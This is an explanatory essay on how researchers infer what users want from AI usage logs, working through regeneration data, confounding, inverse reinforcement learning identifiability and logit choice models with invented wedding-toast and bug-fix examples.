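# Inferring what users want from naturally varying conditions in AI usage logs

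## What do usage logs record, and why do they not show directly what users want?

Companies that run AI services record ordinary use in a deployment log, which shows who sent each request, what the system answered, how long the answer took, and what the person did next. Engineers use the log to bill customers and find faults. Economists and machine-learning researchers use it to try to work out what users value, for instance how much longer people will wait for a better answer.

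The idea depends on people using these services under changing conditions. A condition is any feature of the situation in which someone acts, such as the waiting time, the price, the model version or the options on the screen. Servers become overloaded, prices change and companies replace models with their successors, all for reasons unrelated to any particular user's wishes. If people behave differently when a condition changes, the difference may be a clue to what they wanted. It is hard to judge how good a clue it is, partly because of what a log contains.

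### What is in a log

Here is an invented entry from a chat assistant.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| User | 7f3a91 (a code in place of a name) |
| Time | Tuesday, 21:14:05 |
| Model version | 3.2 |
| Prompt | "Write a toast for my sister's wedding" |
| Answer | a toast of 420 words |
| Waiting time | 6.2 seconds |
| Next action | pressed "Regenerate" after 40 seconds |

Real logs hold only some of these fields. The chat log that outside researchers use most in the work described here is WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) collected it by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models through a public web page, where visitors first had to agree to the collection and sharing of their chats. The first full release holds about a million conversations, along with the time, the model version, the visitor's country and state, and some browser details. Visitors needed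 no account, so the closest thing to a user ID is a scrambled ("hashed") version of the internet address the request came from. This identifies people only roughly, because a whole office or school can share one address, and Zhao and colleagues noticed that some people's addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which follows WildChat users over time, dropped 3,099 addresses that had too many countries, languages or conversations attached to them to be one person, which removed about 677,000 conversations.

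Missing fields can limit what a log shows, even when the log is very large. Another much-used collection, described in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), came from a site where people could chat with one model or compare two side by side. *RAW* (2026), a study of chatbot refusals, notes that the released data have no timestamps or user identifiers. Without these, researchers cannot check whether behaviour changed on the day the service changed, or whether a thousand similar requests came from a thousand people or from one.

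Coding assistants produce a different sort of record. The assistant shows suggested code in grey, and the programmer accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses some 66,000 such events from 113 developers at a large technology company. The log holds the code before the cursor, the suggestion, the time it took to appear, the version of the editing software, whether the developer accepted, and any changes made afterwards. GitHub's guide to usage figures for its Copilot assistant treats a high acceptance rate as a sign that suggestions are relevant and useful. That may be right on average, but programmers often edit code after accepting it. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of how students handle suggestions, classed 71 acceptances as slow, and in 53 of them the student immediately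 modified the code.

Other logs come from services that sell developers access to many models through a single account, such as OpenRouter. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed OpenRouter's records without seeing the text of any request or response. The records included the time of each request, the model and its provider, the delay, the amount of text in and out, whether the user cancelled, and the billing country. A log like this is useful for studying how people react to prices, but the second wedding toast would appear in it only as another request of about the same size.

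Voting sites come closest to recording preferences directly. On compar:IA, a site run by the French government, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for one or call it a tie. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses a log from the site that contains a visitor code, both answers, the time each took, and the votes. But voting is optional, and visitors cast a final vote in 36% of the conversations that remained after automated traffic was removed.

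### One button press, several wants

Chat assistants commonly have a button, like the one described in Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, that generates a new version of the latest answer, with arrows for moving between versions. Users don't have to give a reason for pressing it. The user who asked for the wedding toast may have pressed it because the toast got the groom's name wrong, because 420 words was far too long for a toast, or because they liked it and wanted a second one to choose from.

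Researchers call this kind of behaviour implicit feedback when they read it as a judgement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) studied Chai, a companion-chat app. They assumed that any reply a user regenerated was unsatisfactory and that every other reply was reasonable. They trained a scoring model on those labels, had the chatbot draft several replies each time, and showed users the one with the best score. After thirty days, 24.7% more users were still using the app than with the unscored chatbot. A second scoring model, trained to predict whether the conversation would continue, increased that number by only 12.1%, but it lengthened conversations by 23.6%, compared with 3.6% for the first model. The choice of which behaviour to treat as approval therefore changed the product. The result is also decent evidence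 that many of the replies users regenerated on Chai were poor, though it doesn't show how many. Returning to an app for a month is also a behaviour that researchers have to interpret.

Users may also repeat a request because they enjoy the results. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, examined more than 500,000 English-language WildChat conversations and found people who repeatedly ask for variations of the same story, some of them for months. One user made more than 30 near-identical requests about a news editor who travels back to 1994. Gupta and colleagues attribute some of this repetition to dissatisfaction with the story so far, but argue that in many cases people enjoy seeing it come out differently each time. The users are anonymous, so researchers can't ask them why they repeated their requests.

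Users also complain for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the writing. Before attributing a complaint to the answer, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers whether the prompt was unclear or the model refused the request.

### What the press reveals

In economics, a revealed preference is a ranking of options inferred from what people choose rather than what they say. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that online platforms assume in nearly all their models of users that choices reveal what people want, and that this assumption can fail badly. For example, a party guest who has emptied the bowl of crisps may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. Even if people do choose what they want, the button press is still ambiguous.

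It helps to write the choice down. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome (machine-learning researchers say reward). Since the first toast stays available behind the arrows, a user who weighs things up will press when

*extra utility from having a second toast > utility lost by waiting for it.*

The press shows that the left side of the inequality was larger. But the left side is large both when the first toast was useless and when it was fine and the user likes having a choice, so we can't tell from one inequality which was the case.

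More records of the same kind would not show why users regenerate a response, because different explanations can predict the same rate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that users regenerate 12% of toasts. At least three explanations fit. Perhaps 12% of toasts contain a mistake, and users regenerate all of those and no others. Perhaps all the toasts are good, and 12% of users want a second one to compare. Or perhaps a fifth of the toasts are too long and users regenerate 30% of those, which makes 6% of all toasts, while users who get a good toast regenerate it 7.5% of the time for variety, which makes another 6%. A million more records would only make the 12% estimate more precise.

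A quantity is identified if only one value of it could have produced the data. The regeneration rate is identified here, but the share of users who disliked their toast is not, and more data of the same kind would not change that. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the general problem, that many different reward functions can account for the same observed behaviour, as a challenge shared by economics and machine learning.

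Records from changed conditions can help show why people regenerate wedding toasts when more records from the same conditions cannot. Suppose the company introduces a model that writes toasts half as long. The regeneration rate should fall if people were regenerating toasts because they were too long, but hardly change if they wanted variety. This inference depends on assumptions from outside the data. The new model must be no better at getting the groom's name right, and roughly the same sort of people must still be asking for toasts.

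### Two ways to be misled

The second proviso is an example of a wider problem, confounding. A confounder influences both the condition and the choice, and so creates a misleading association between them. The difficulty of a request can be a confounder when an analyst studies whether waiting makes people harder to please. A toast for a family with two stepfathers and a feud may take the model longer to write and also be easier to get wrong, so people could regenerate more often after long waits even if the waiting itself had no effect. Chen and colleagues identify this problem in their own data, where hard questions draw long answers, which take more time.

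The misleading association can even suggest an absurd preference, such as that programmers like waiting. In the coding log, Jiang and colleagues found that accepted suggestions took longer to generate than rejected ones. They guess that the model writes better code when it has more time.

The reasons some users give for asking again may not apply to users who ask again without explanation. Some type "shorter, please" where others silently repeat the request. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the messages in WildChat. They found that 26.5% were new attempts at an earlier request with clarification or feedback added, while 4.8% repeated the request with nothing new. People in the larger group may well explain themselves because they have a definite complaint, while people who just want another version have nothing to explain.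 This would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or events on record differ from those that are not. Applying the larger group's reasons to the smaller group would then overstate dissatisfaction by an unknown amount.

### Predicting behaviour and inferring goals

Some uses of the logs don't require knowing why users regenerate responses. For example, a company can use the 12% rate to forecast tomorrow's regenerations and rent enough computers.

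Jiang and colleagues built a model that predicts, before a code suggestion appears on screen, whether the developer will accept it. It was right 97.3% of the time on data with the natural mix of accepted and rejected suggestions, and 92.2% of the time when the two were equally common. Its most useful inputs were the version of the editing software and the developer's past acceptance rate, neither of which shows what the developer was trying to do at that moment. Jiang and colleagues say that the most important factor, the match between the code and the developer's intent, cannot be observed when the suggestion appears.

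Older software versions were associated with more acceptances. The company's explanation is that its model had learned from old code and suited the newer software less well. If the company retrained the model on recent code, an old version could suddenly stop predicting acceptance, even though what developers want hadn't changed. A predictor learns the regularities of the conditions in its training data, and its predictions may fail when those conditions change.

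Inferring goals is an attempt to find something that stays the same when conditions change. Rawat and Rust give an example from outside AI. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past sales records could not show on their own how people would respond to a much lower one. Economists therefore used the choices Danish car owners made under the high tax to estimate what they want from a car, and then computed what people with those wants would do under other taxes. They concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, increase revenue and cut emissions.

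The same applies to the toast. If regenerating has always been free and the company is considering a ten-cent charge, the historical 12% doesn't show how often people would regenerate at that price. An estimate of how much people value a second toast relative to money would help predict this, but only if the estimate is right. A wrong account of people's goals can fit the old data perfectly and still fail once the charge is introduced. Rawat and Rust also acknowledge that simpler methods can predict the effects of some changes if the past data contain enough variation of the relevant kind. For example, if the company had already changed its price a dozen times, it might be able to predict the effect of another change without a theory of what its users want.

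### Found and designed variation

There are two ways to get that variation. The first is for a company to create it, as Irvine and colleagues did when they added an artificial delay to Chai's replies. One extra second shortened conversations by about 3%, and two seconds shortened them by about 6%. In their live tests, they drew separate groups of users at random, so any systematic difference between the groups afterwards came from the treatment and not from who was in them.

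The other way is to find it. Until October 2026, compar:IA's server handled requests in a way that let one slow model delay everyone, and Chen and colleagues use the resulting delays. A visitor who asked for a toast could wait longer because a stranger had sent a different request to a slow model. This is a natural experiment, a change in conditions that nobody made for research but that affects people as if by chance. Economists call such a delay an instrument when they use it to study something else and it meets some strict conditions. *Natural Experiments* (2020) defines a natural experiment as one in which the researcher neither designs nor carries out the rule that decides who gets which condition.

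With naturally varying conditions, researchers can study users without interrupting them with surveys or deliberately slowing the service. The users also have real stakes, as when someone is writing a toast for a wedding they will attend. In the laboratory, as Chen and colleagues point out, participants have to finish the task they are given, so whether they keep asking questions depends partly on the task. Because the service already keeps the logs, the data costs almost nothing extra to collect.

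Analysts can collect data from a natural experiment without running a trial, but they usually have to make more assumptions than an experimenter does. Chai's researchers knew how users had ended up in each group because they had put them there. In a natural experiment the assignment rule is unknown, which is why *Natural Experiments* classes it as an observational study, in which the researcher only watches. For example, schools and universities use compar:IA a great deal. If the server slows down because a class of thirty has just logged on, and the pupils stop after one question because the lesson is over, the log will show long waits followed by people leaving, even though the waits didn't cause them to leave. To conclude that waiting makes users leave, an analyst has to rule out this explanation using knowledge of the server and the school day.

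## How much must conditions vary before behaviour pins down goals?

Even if an analyst has dealt with every confounder, so that the changes recorded in a log affect users as if at random, those changes might be too few, or of the wrong kind, to single out one account of what users want. Economists first encountered this problem when studying shopping.

### Budgets that cross

In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory entirely on behaviour. He asked what conditions people's purchases should satisfy if they are choosing what they like best (Forges and Minelli, *Afriat's Theorem for General Budgets*, 2006).

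A single purchase can't fail such a test, because some utility function always fits it. For example, an AI service might charge 1 credit for a quick answer and 2 for a deep one in March, and a customer might spend 18 credits on 2 quick answers and 8 deep ones. Perhaps she loves deep answers. If she had spent the same 18 credits on 8 quick answers and 5 deep ones, we could have said that she likes a mixture.

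In April the prices swap, and she spends her 18 credits on 8 quick answers and 2 deep ones. In March she could have bought April's bundle for 12 credits and had 6 left for more answers, so she must have preferred March's bundle. By the same reasoning, she must have preferred April's bundle in April, when March's would have cost 12 credits. No utility function that rises with the number of answers can fit both months. This contradiction is possible because the two budgets cross, meaning that each allows some bundles the other doesn't.

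The contradiction can also run through a longer chain, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that such cycles are the only thing that can go wrong. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem and give a short proof. Purchases fit some utility function that rises with every good if and only if they contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. To check this, a computer looks for a utility number *u* for each purchase and a positive number *λ* for each purchase such that, for every pair *s* and *t*,

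*u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at those prices).*

If such numbers exist, they can be turned into a utility function for all bundles, including those the customer never bought.

The requirement that more is better can't be dropped. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a customer who is indifferent between all bundles could buy anything, so a constant utility function fits every set of purchases. They also note that indifference is harder to rule out when goods come in whole units, as answers do. If our customer's leftover credits had been too few to buy another answer, she might have been indifferent between the two bundles.

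Afriat's test can show that no sensible utility function fits the purchases. Passing the test is much less informative, because many different sets of numbers usually satisfy its inequalities.

### Choices that lead to further choices

The test also treats each purchase as a single, finished decision, but a user who regenerates a wedding toast gets another toast and has to decide again. The standard model for such situations is the Markov decision process, which has five parts: the states a person can be in, the actions open to them, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the reward for taking each action in each state, and a discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later.

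About the smallest model that can describe the toast has two states and two actions. The draft on the screen is either flawed or good, and the user either accepts it or regenerates it. Accepting leaves the draft as it is, while regenerating replaces it with a new one that is good with probability 0.5. The user can come back to the draft at the next step and choose again. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for 90% of the same reward now. Suppose also that the log records which drafts were flawed. This is a generous assumption, since often only the user knows details such as the groom's name.

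Real people don't do the same thing every time they are in the same state, so the model needs some randomness. Let *Q(s, a)* be the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*: the reward now, plus the discounted value of whatever follows. The usual rule, called softmax, is

*probability of a in state s = exp Q(s, a) ÷ (the sum of exp Q(s, b) over all available actions b).*

If accepting and regenerating have the same long-run value, the user does each half the time. If accepting has a value 1.39 higher, the user accepts four times as often as they regenerate.

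Economists and machine-learning researchers developed this rule separately. In the economists' version, called dynamic discrete choice, the randomness represents passing influences that the user knows about and the analyst doesn't, such as being in a hurry. In inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, one common version assumes instead that people get a small bonus for keeping their behaviour varied. Rawat and Rust survey both fields and trace how they converged on the same formulas. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, under standard choices of scale, the two models give identical probabilities for every sequence of states and actions. Logs therefore can't be used to distinguish them, and a result about one holds for the other. With a discount factor of zero, the rule becomes the logit model that economists use for one-off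 choices.

### One log, two rewards

Suppose users regenerate 50% of flawed toasts and 20% of good ones, and the log is so large that both rates are certain. Two different rewards can produce exactly those rates.

| | Repair reward | Impulse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a flawed toast | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerate a flawed toast | −0.45 | 0 |
| Accept a good toast | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Regenerate a good toast | −0.37 | −0.92 |

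Under the repair reward, a good toast is worth 1 more than a flawed one, counting everything that follows. Regenerating a flawed toast lowers reward by 0.45 now and gives an even chance of that gain one step later, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45. The two cancel, so users, who dislike the wait but want the toast fixed, regenerate half the time.

Under the impulse reward, users can expect the same future reward after a flawed toast as after a good one, so they have no reason to think ahead. They regenerate half of the flawed toasts because, at that moment, they are indifferent between regenerating a toast and keeping it.

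The impulse reward comes from the repair reward by a trick called reward shaping. Give each state *s* any number *φ(s)*, called its potential, and define a new reward

*r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected potential of the next state) − φ(s),*

where *γ* is the discount factor. In the table the potential is 0 for a flawed toast and 1 for a good one. Regenerating a flawed toast therefore gains 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, accepting a good one loses 0.1, and regenerating a good one loses 0.55.

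The additions cancel out over time, so they don't change behaviour. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the user is about to reach, and the next step subtracts the same amount. Over the whole future, only the starting state's potential remains, with a minus sign. That amount is the same whatever the user does, so it can't affect any choice.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that under the softmax rule, two rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment (the transition probabilities together with the discount factor) differ only by a term of this form, and that every choice of potential gives a reward that fits. They also count the numbers that remain unknown. With *n* states and *k* actions there are *n × k* rewards to find, but the log supplies only *n × (k − 1)* independent probabilities, because the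 probabilities in each state add up to one. So *n* numbers remain free. The toast example has four rewards and two observed rates, which leaves two free numbers. One is harmless, since adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. The other is how much better off a user is with a good toast than with a flawed one, which is probably what the company wanted to know.

Economists had reached much the same conclusion earlier. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that an analyst must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences, and the present and future utility of one reference action before they can recover the utilities of the other actions. Different choices of these give different utilities that fit the data equally well.

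van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that a log can identify how much better one way of behaving is than another even when it doesn't identify the reward. Shaping changes the total value of every way of behaving by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. An analyst could therefore work out from the first log alone how much users would lose if they always accepted the first toast, as long as the model stayed the same.

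### What an update adds

Now suppose the company updates the model so that regenerating gives a good toast with probability 0.8. The two rewards no longer predict the same behaviour.

Under the repair reward, regenerating becomes more attractive, so users should now regenerate 54% of flawed toasts and 25% of good ones (the second figure rises because a worse replacement is now less likely). Under the impulse reward, the rates should stay at 50% and 20%. To keep matching the repair reward, the impulse reward would have to add 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for regenerating a flawed toast, but it still adds only 0.45. The shortfall is 0.27 for both flawed and good toasts. The impulse reward therefore predicts the behaviour of someone who has the repair reward but gets 0.27 less reward from each regeneration.

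A log that covers both versions could thus decide between the two. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for whether two environments differ enough to distinguish every possible reward, up to a constant. For each environment and action, the test multiplies the table of transition probabilities by the discount factor and subtracts it from the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). It places the results for the two environments side by side, then stacks these pairs, one for each action, on top of each other. The log identifies the reward, up to a constant, if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none can be made by adding and scaling the others.

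For the toast, 2|S| − 1 is 3, and the matrix is this:

| | Old model, flawed | Old model, good | New model, flawed | New model, good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, flawed | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Accept, good | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Regenerate, flawed | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.82 | −0.72 |
| Regenerate, good | −0.45 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.28 |

The third row minus the fourth equals ten times the first row minus ten times the second, so one row is redundant. The other three are independent, so the rank is 3 and the condition holds. If the update had left the probability at 0.5, the right half of the table would repeat the left half and the rank would be only 2.

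Two environments are often enough to pin down goals. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair was enough. Two groups of users with the same reward but different discount factors can also be enough, even if the model never changes. One person who adapts as the environment changes supplies the same information as different people would, and this is closer to what a log contains.

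A change of price doesn't count as a second environment in this sense. A ten-cent charge lowers the reward for regenerating by the same amount under both accounts and doesn't change the chance of a good toast, so both still predict the same behaviour. An analyst therefore can't use the charge to learn why people regenerate, but can forecast its effect without knowing why, provided they know how much ten cents matters to users.

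The result also depends on what the reward is attached to. I treated the 0.45 difference between the two rewards as part of how pressing the button feels, so it stayed the same after the update. If it were a bonus for receiving a good toast, its expected size would have risen to 0.72 along with the probability, and the two accounts would have agreed again. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 proof that shaping of this second kind leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment, so no change of conditions can detect it and no prediction of behaviour depends on it.

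### Different, but barely

The rank condition is either met or not, and it can be met even when the data are nearly useless. If the update had raised the chance of a good toast from 0.5 to only 0.51, the rank would still be 3. But the gap between the two accounts would be 0.009 instead of 0.27, and ordinary noise in the regeneration rates could easily hide a gap that small.

Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, work out how fast the information disappears as variation shrinks. They study firms that respond to one another, where the useful variation comes from changes in what a rival does. In the simplest case, variation ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as much data. By the same rule of thumb, a gap 30 times smaller in the toast example needs roughly 900 times as many records.

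They also looked at real data on two US airlines. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 route-quarter combinations, so its presence varied little. Some of the effects of its presence on its rival's payoffs passed the rank test, but even the most precisely measured of these had a margin of uncertainty about six times as wide as the whole range of behaviour in the data.

Analysts also have to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors in the estimates can make two identical environments look different. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter version of their test, which two environments pass only if the difference between them is large compared with the estimation error.

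### Conditions that users can't influence

Many of the conditions that vary in an AI service, such as server load and the time of day, are beyond an individual user's control. Rolland and colleagues call such a condition an exogenous variable if its next value depends only on its current value. They prove that when the state includes an exogenous variable, no number of environments can identify the whole reward.

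Suppose a busy server makes using a chatbot worse by the same amount whether the user waits, regenerates or leaves. That loss can't affect any choice, because the user can't make the server less busy. A log can therefore show that people are more willing to leave at busy times, but not how much worse off they are overall at those times.

An analyst can get around this by making an assumption. Van der Laan and colleagues mention a common one, which is to give an outside option, such as leaving, a reward of zero in every state. This is reasonable if leaving is equally unpleasant at all hours, but not if the busy hours come just before homework is due.

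Another solution is to restrict what the reward can depend on. Rolland and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, the analyst only has to find the weights, which can be possible even with an exogenous variable. They tested this on a simulated firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. Without this restriction, the rank was 552, short of the 799 that the condition required. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they could recover the weights exactly.

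For the toast, such a restriction can even make the update unnecessary. If we assume that a good toast brings the same benefit at every step, and that regenerating carries the same penalty whichever toast is showing, only one reward fits the first log. It gives a benefit of 0.62 per step for a good toast and a penalty of 0.69 for each regeneration. But this inference relies on the assumption instead of on variation, and the assumption may be false. Under it, the regeneration rates after the update should be 56% and 28%. If they turned out to be 54% and 25%, in a log large enough to detect the difference, the assumption would be wrong.

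We may also not need to find the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues show that old data are enough to predict behaviour in a new environment if observing people there would tell us nothing more about their reward. Any reward that fits the old data then gives the right prediction. In one of their simulations, an agent crosses a grid while wind pushes it about. The wind is exogenous, so the reward is never fully identified. But after observing agents under four wind patterns, the researchers could predict behaviour under any other pattern. Similarly, data from two levels of volatility were enough to predict the firm's investment at a level 15 times higher than the larger of the two.

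### Choosing the conditions

A researcher who can choose the environments is much better placed to infer goals. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an experimenter who can decide where every action leads, much as a psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze. It assumes that the reward depends only on the state and that the experimenter sees what the subject would do in every state.

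Their procedure begins as a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the subject choose one from each pair, which halves the candidates for the best state in every round. A second tournament finds the worst state. The subject then chooses between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the two are about equally attractive. The odds at that point give the state's value. Since one experiment can test all the states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. For a thousand states and an error of at most 1% of the range, I calculate about 27 experiments.

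Amin and Singh call this much control unrealistic. They also consider an experimenter who must pick from a fixed collection of environments, and show that always picking the one that should rule out the most remaining rewards works nearly as well as possible.

Someone who relies on naturally occurring variation can't choose the conditions. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) compare a learner that chooses its own tasks with one that must take whatever tasks come. They can't guarantee that the second learner will ever identify the reward, since the same task might come up every day, but they can limit the number of serious mistakes it makes when acting on a person's behalf. It learns little from familiar tasks but can already handle them, and an unfamiliar task may lead to a mistake from which it learns. This guarantee relies on the person demonstrating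 the right behaviour after each mistake. Chatbot users don't have to do that, and many leave instead.

### A hundred million trips

The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of relies on naturally occurring variation. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred what travellers want in a route from 110 million trips with the travellers' identities removed. The states are 200 million stretches of road and the actions are turns. Travellers chose their own destinations, such as work or the shops, and each destination creates a slightly different decision problem on the same roads.

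Google's existing method chose the fastest route, with penalties that engineers had set by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The inferred reward, which has 360 million parameters, exactly matched the routes travellers took 15.9% more often than this method for cars and 24.1% more often for mopeds and other two-wheelers. For cars worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from about 43% to 50%.

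Google still can't determine from this what drivers value. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same trips, and the variety in destinations doesn't remove that ambiguity. Suppose the reward falls by one unit when a driver enters a certain district and rises by one unit when they leave. The total reward for every route between the same two places changes by the same amount, so no trip could reveal the difference. The unidentified part of the reward doesn't matter for Google's navigation problem, because the best route stays the same.

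Some of the inferred values don't reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, though the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model fitted their routes by assigning the gated stretch a large positive reward. This was a good correction to the map, but anyone who read the reward as a preference would wrongly conclude that Nottingham drivers like going through gates.

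### What the theorems assume about users

Even if we set aside people who make systematic mistakes, usage logs put a strain on several assumptions behind these results.

Inferring goals from varying conditions requires that the goals stay the same while the conditions change. Liu and Lin state this assumption explicitly and warn that differences between markets or dates don't automatically help. For example, a model update may make toasts funnier as well as changing who asks for them, so that a good toast from the new model is worth more than one from the old model. The analyst would then be treating two different rewards as the same.

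Another assumption is that users know how the system behaves. Magnac and Thesmar assume that people have correct expectations about what each action leads to, and call this quite a strong assumption. It is especially strong just after an update. Suppose users have the repair reward but haven't noticed that the model is better, so they still expect a good toast half the time. They will keep regenerating 50% of flawed toasts and 20% of good ones. The impulse reward predicts the same rates, so an analyst who assumes that users know about the improvement will conclude that they don't care about getting a better toast. Waiting a few weeks for people to learn may help, but a longer wait gives their goals or the mix of users more time to change.

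The analyst also needs to know the discount factor. Van der Laan and colleagues treat it as known, because estimating it from choices requires further assumptions or other information. I picked 0.9 for the toast, but nothing in the first log supports that number over any other. Magnac and Thesmar note that a model of people who ignore the future can fit such data just as well as a model of people who plan ahead. Records from after the update would help a little, because they bring the number of observed rates to four. There are only three differences in reward to find, so in this small example the analyst could use the spare rate to estimate the discount factor. The estimate would be fragile because it depends on a very small shift in how often people accept good toasts relative to flawed ones.

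## How do choice models turn picks into measured values?

When a choice doesn't lead to further choices, an analyst can ignore the discount factor. For example, if a programmer sees two finished fixes for a bug and keeps one, the analyst can ask how much the programmer cared about the differences between them. The usual tool is a discrete-choice model, which uses the options' features to estimate the probability of picking each one. The economist Daniel McFadden developed the standard version around 1970 and tested it by predicting how many commuters would use a railway that hadn't opened.

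### Utility plus noise

Transport planners at the time used "gravity models", in which the number of trips between two districts rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that it was very hard to predict the effect of a new railway with these models. He proposed modelling individual travellers instead, and describing each way of getting to work by features such as the wait and the walk to the stop. A new railway could then be described as a new combination of features that people already dealt with.

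McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, gave this idea a theory, now called random utility. A person's utility from option *j* is

*U(j) = v(j) + ε(j),*

where *v* depends on the features the analyst has recorded and *ε*, the noise, is everything else that mattered to that person at that moment. The person picks the option with the highest total. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2000), in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden*, contrasts this with earlier work by psychologists, who had treated choice itself as partly random.

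To get probabilities, we need to assume something about the noise. McFadden's model draws each *ε* independently from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below *x* is exp(−e^(−*x*)). Its main attraction is that it makes the algebra easy. Let *T(j)* = exp(−*U(j)*), so that the option with the highest utility has the lowest *T*. The probability that *T(j)* exceeds some number *t* then works out as exp(−*w(j)* × *t*), where *w(j)* = exp *v(j)*. This is also the formula for how long you wait for a bus that is equally likely to turn up at any moment and comes *w(j)* times an hour on average. Picking the best option is therefore like taking whichever bus comes first. If route *i* runs three buses an hour and all the routes together run ten, the first bus is from route *i* with probability 3/10. In general,

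*probability of picking i = exp v(i) ÷ (the sum of exp v(j) over all options j).*

This is the logit model, the one-off case of the softmax rule.

With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

*probability of picking A = exp v(A) ÷ (exp v(A) + exp v(B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(v(A) − v(B)))).*

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published the same rule for pairwise comparisons in 1952. In their version, each contestant has a strength, and A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If the strength is exp *v*, the two models are identical. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, adding terms for the length, formatting and loading time of the answers.

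Companies also use it to train reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during its training. Developers show people pairs of answers and adjust the reward model until this formula, applied to the difference between its two scores, predicts which answer people preferred. The scores are therefore utilities in McFadden's sense and have the same limitations.

### Sixteen seconds for a correct answer

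As with rewards, picks reveal only differences in utility, so a score of zero has no meaning until someone assigns it to an option. For the same reason, a user's age can affect her choice only by changing how much she likes one answer relative to another, not by making her equally happier or unhappier with every answer.

We can also measure those differences only relative to the noise. If we doubled every *v* and the spread of the noise, everyone would still pick the same options. Analysts therefore fix the size of the noise, usually at a standard deviation of about 1.28, and measure everything else in the resulting units. This means values from two sites aren't directly comparable. If voters on one site read less carefully, their picks will be noisier and all their measured values will be smaller, even if they want exactly the same things as voters on the other site.

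Ratios of values avoid this problem. Suppose 69% of users pick a correct bug fix over an incorrect one when both arrive together, and 57.4% do when the correct one arrives 10 seconds later than the other. The formula implies that the difference in utility is the natural logarithm of the odds, which is ln(69 ÷ 31) = 0.8 in the first case and ln(57.4 ÷ 42.6) = 0.3 in the second. So correctness raises utility by 0.8, and waiting ten seconds lowers it by 0.5, or 0.05 per second. The ratio of these values, 0.8 ÷ 0.05, means that a user would wait 16 seconds for a correct fix. Picks should split evenly at that delay, and only a third of users should still pick the correct fix after a 30-second delay.

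If the noise were twice as large, the analyst would find values of 0.4 and 0.025. The share picking the correct fix after ten seconds would drop to 54%, but the willingness to wait would still be 16 seconds.

If the log also contained prices, the same division would give users' willingness to pay. If each cent lowered utility by 0.04, a correct fix would be worth 20 cents and avoiding a second's wait would be worth 1.25 cents.

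With a thousand votes in each of the two comparisons, the margin of error would put the 16-second estimate anywhere from about 12 to 20 seconds. The calculation also assumes that the sixteenth second of delay is as annoying as the first, which can't be checked using only delays of zero and ten seconds. Real studies have many features, so a computer searches for the values that make the recorded picks most probable, but this method still needs similar assumptions.

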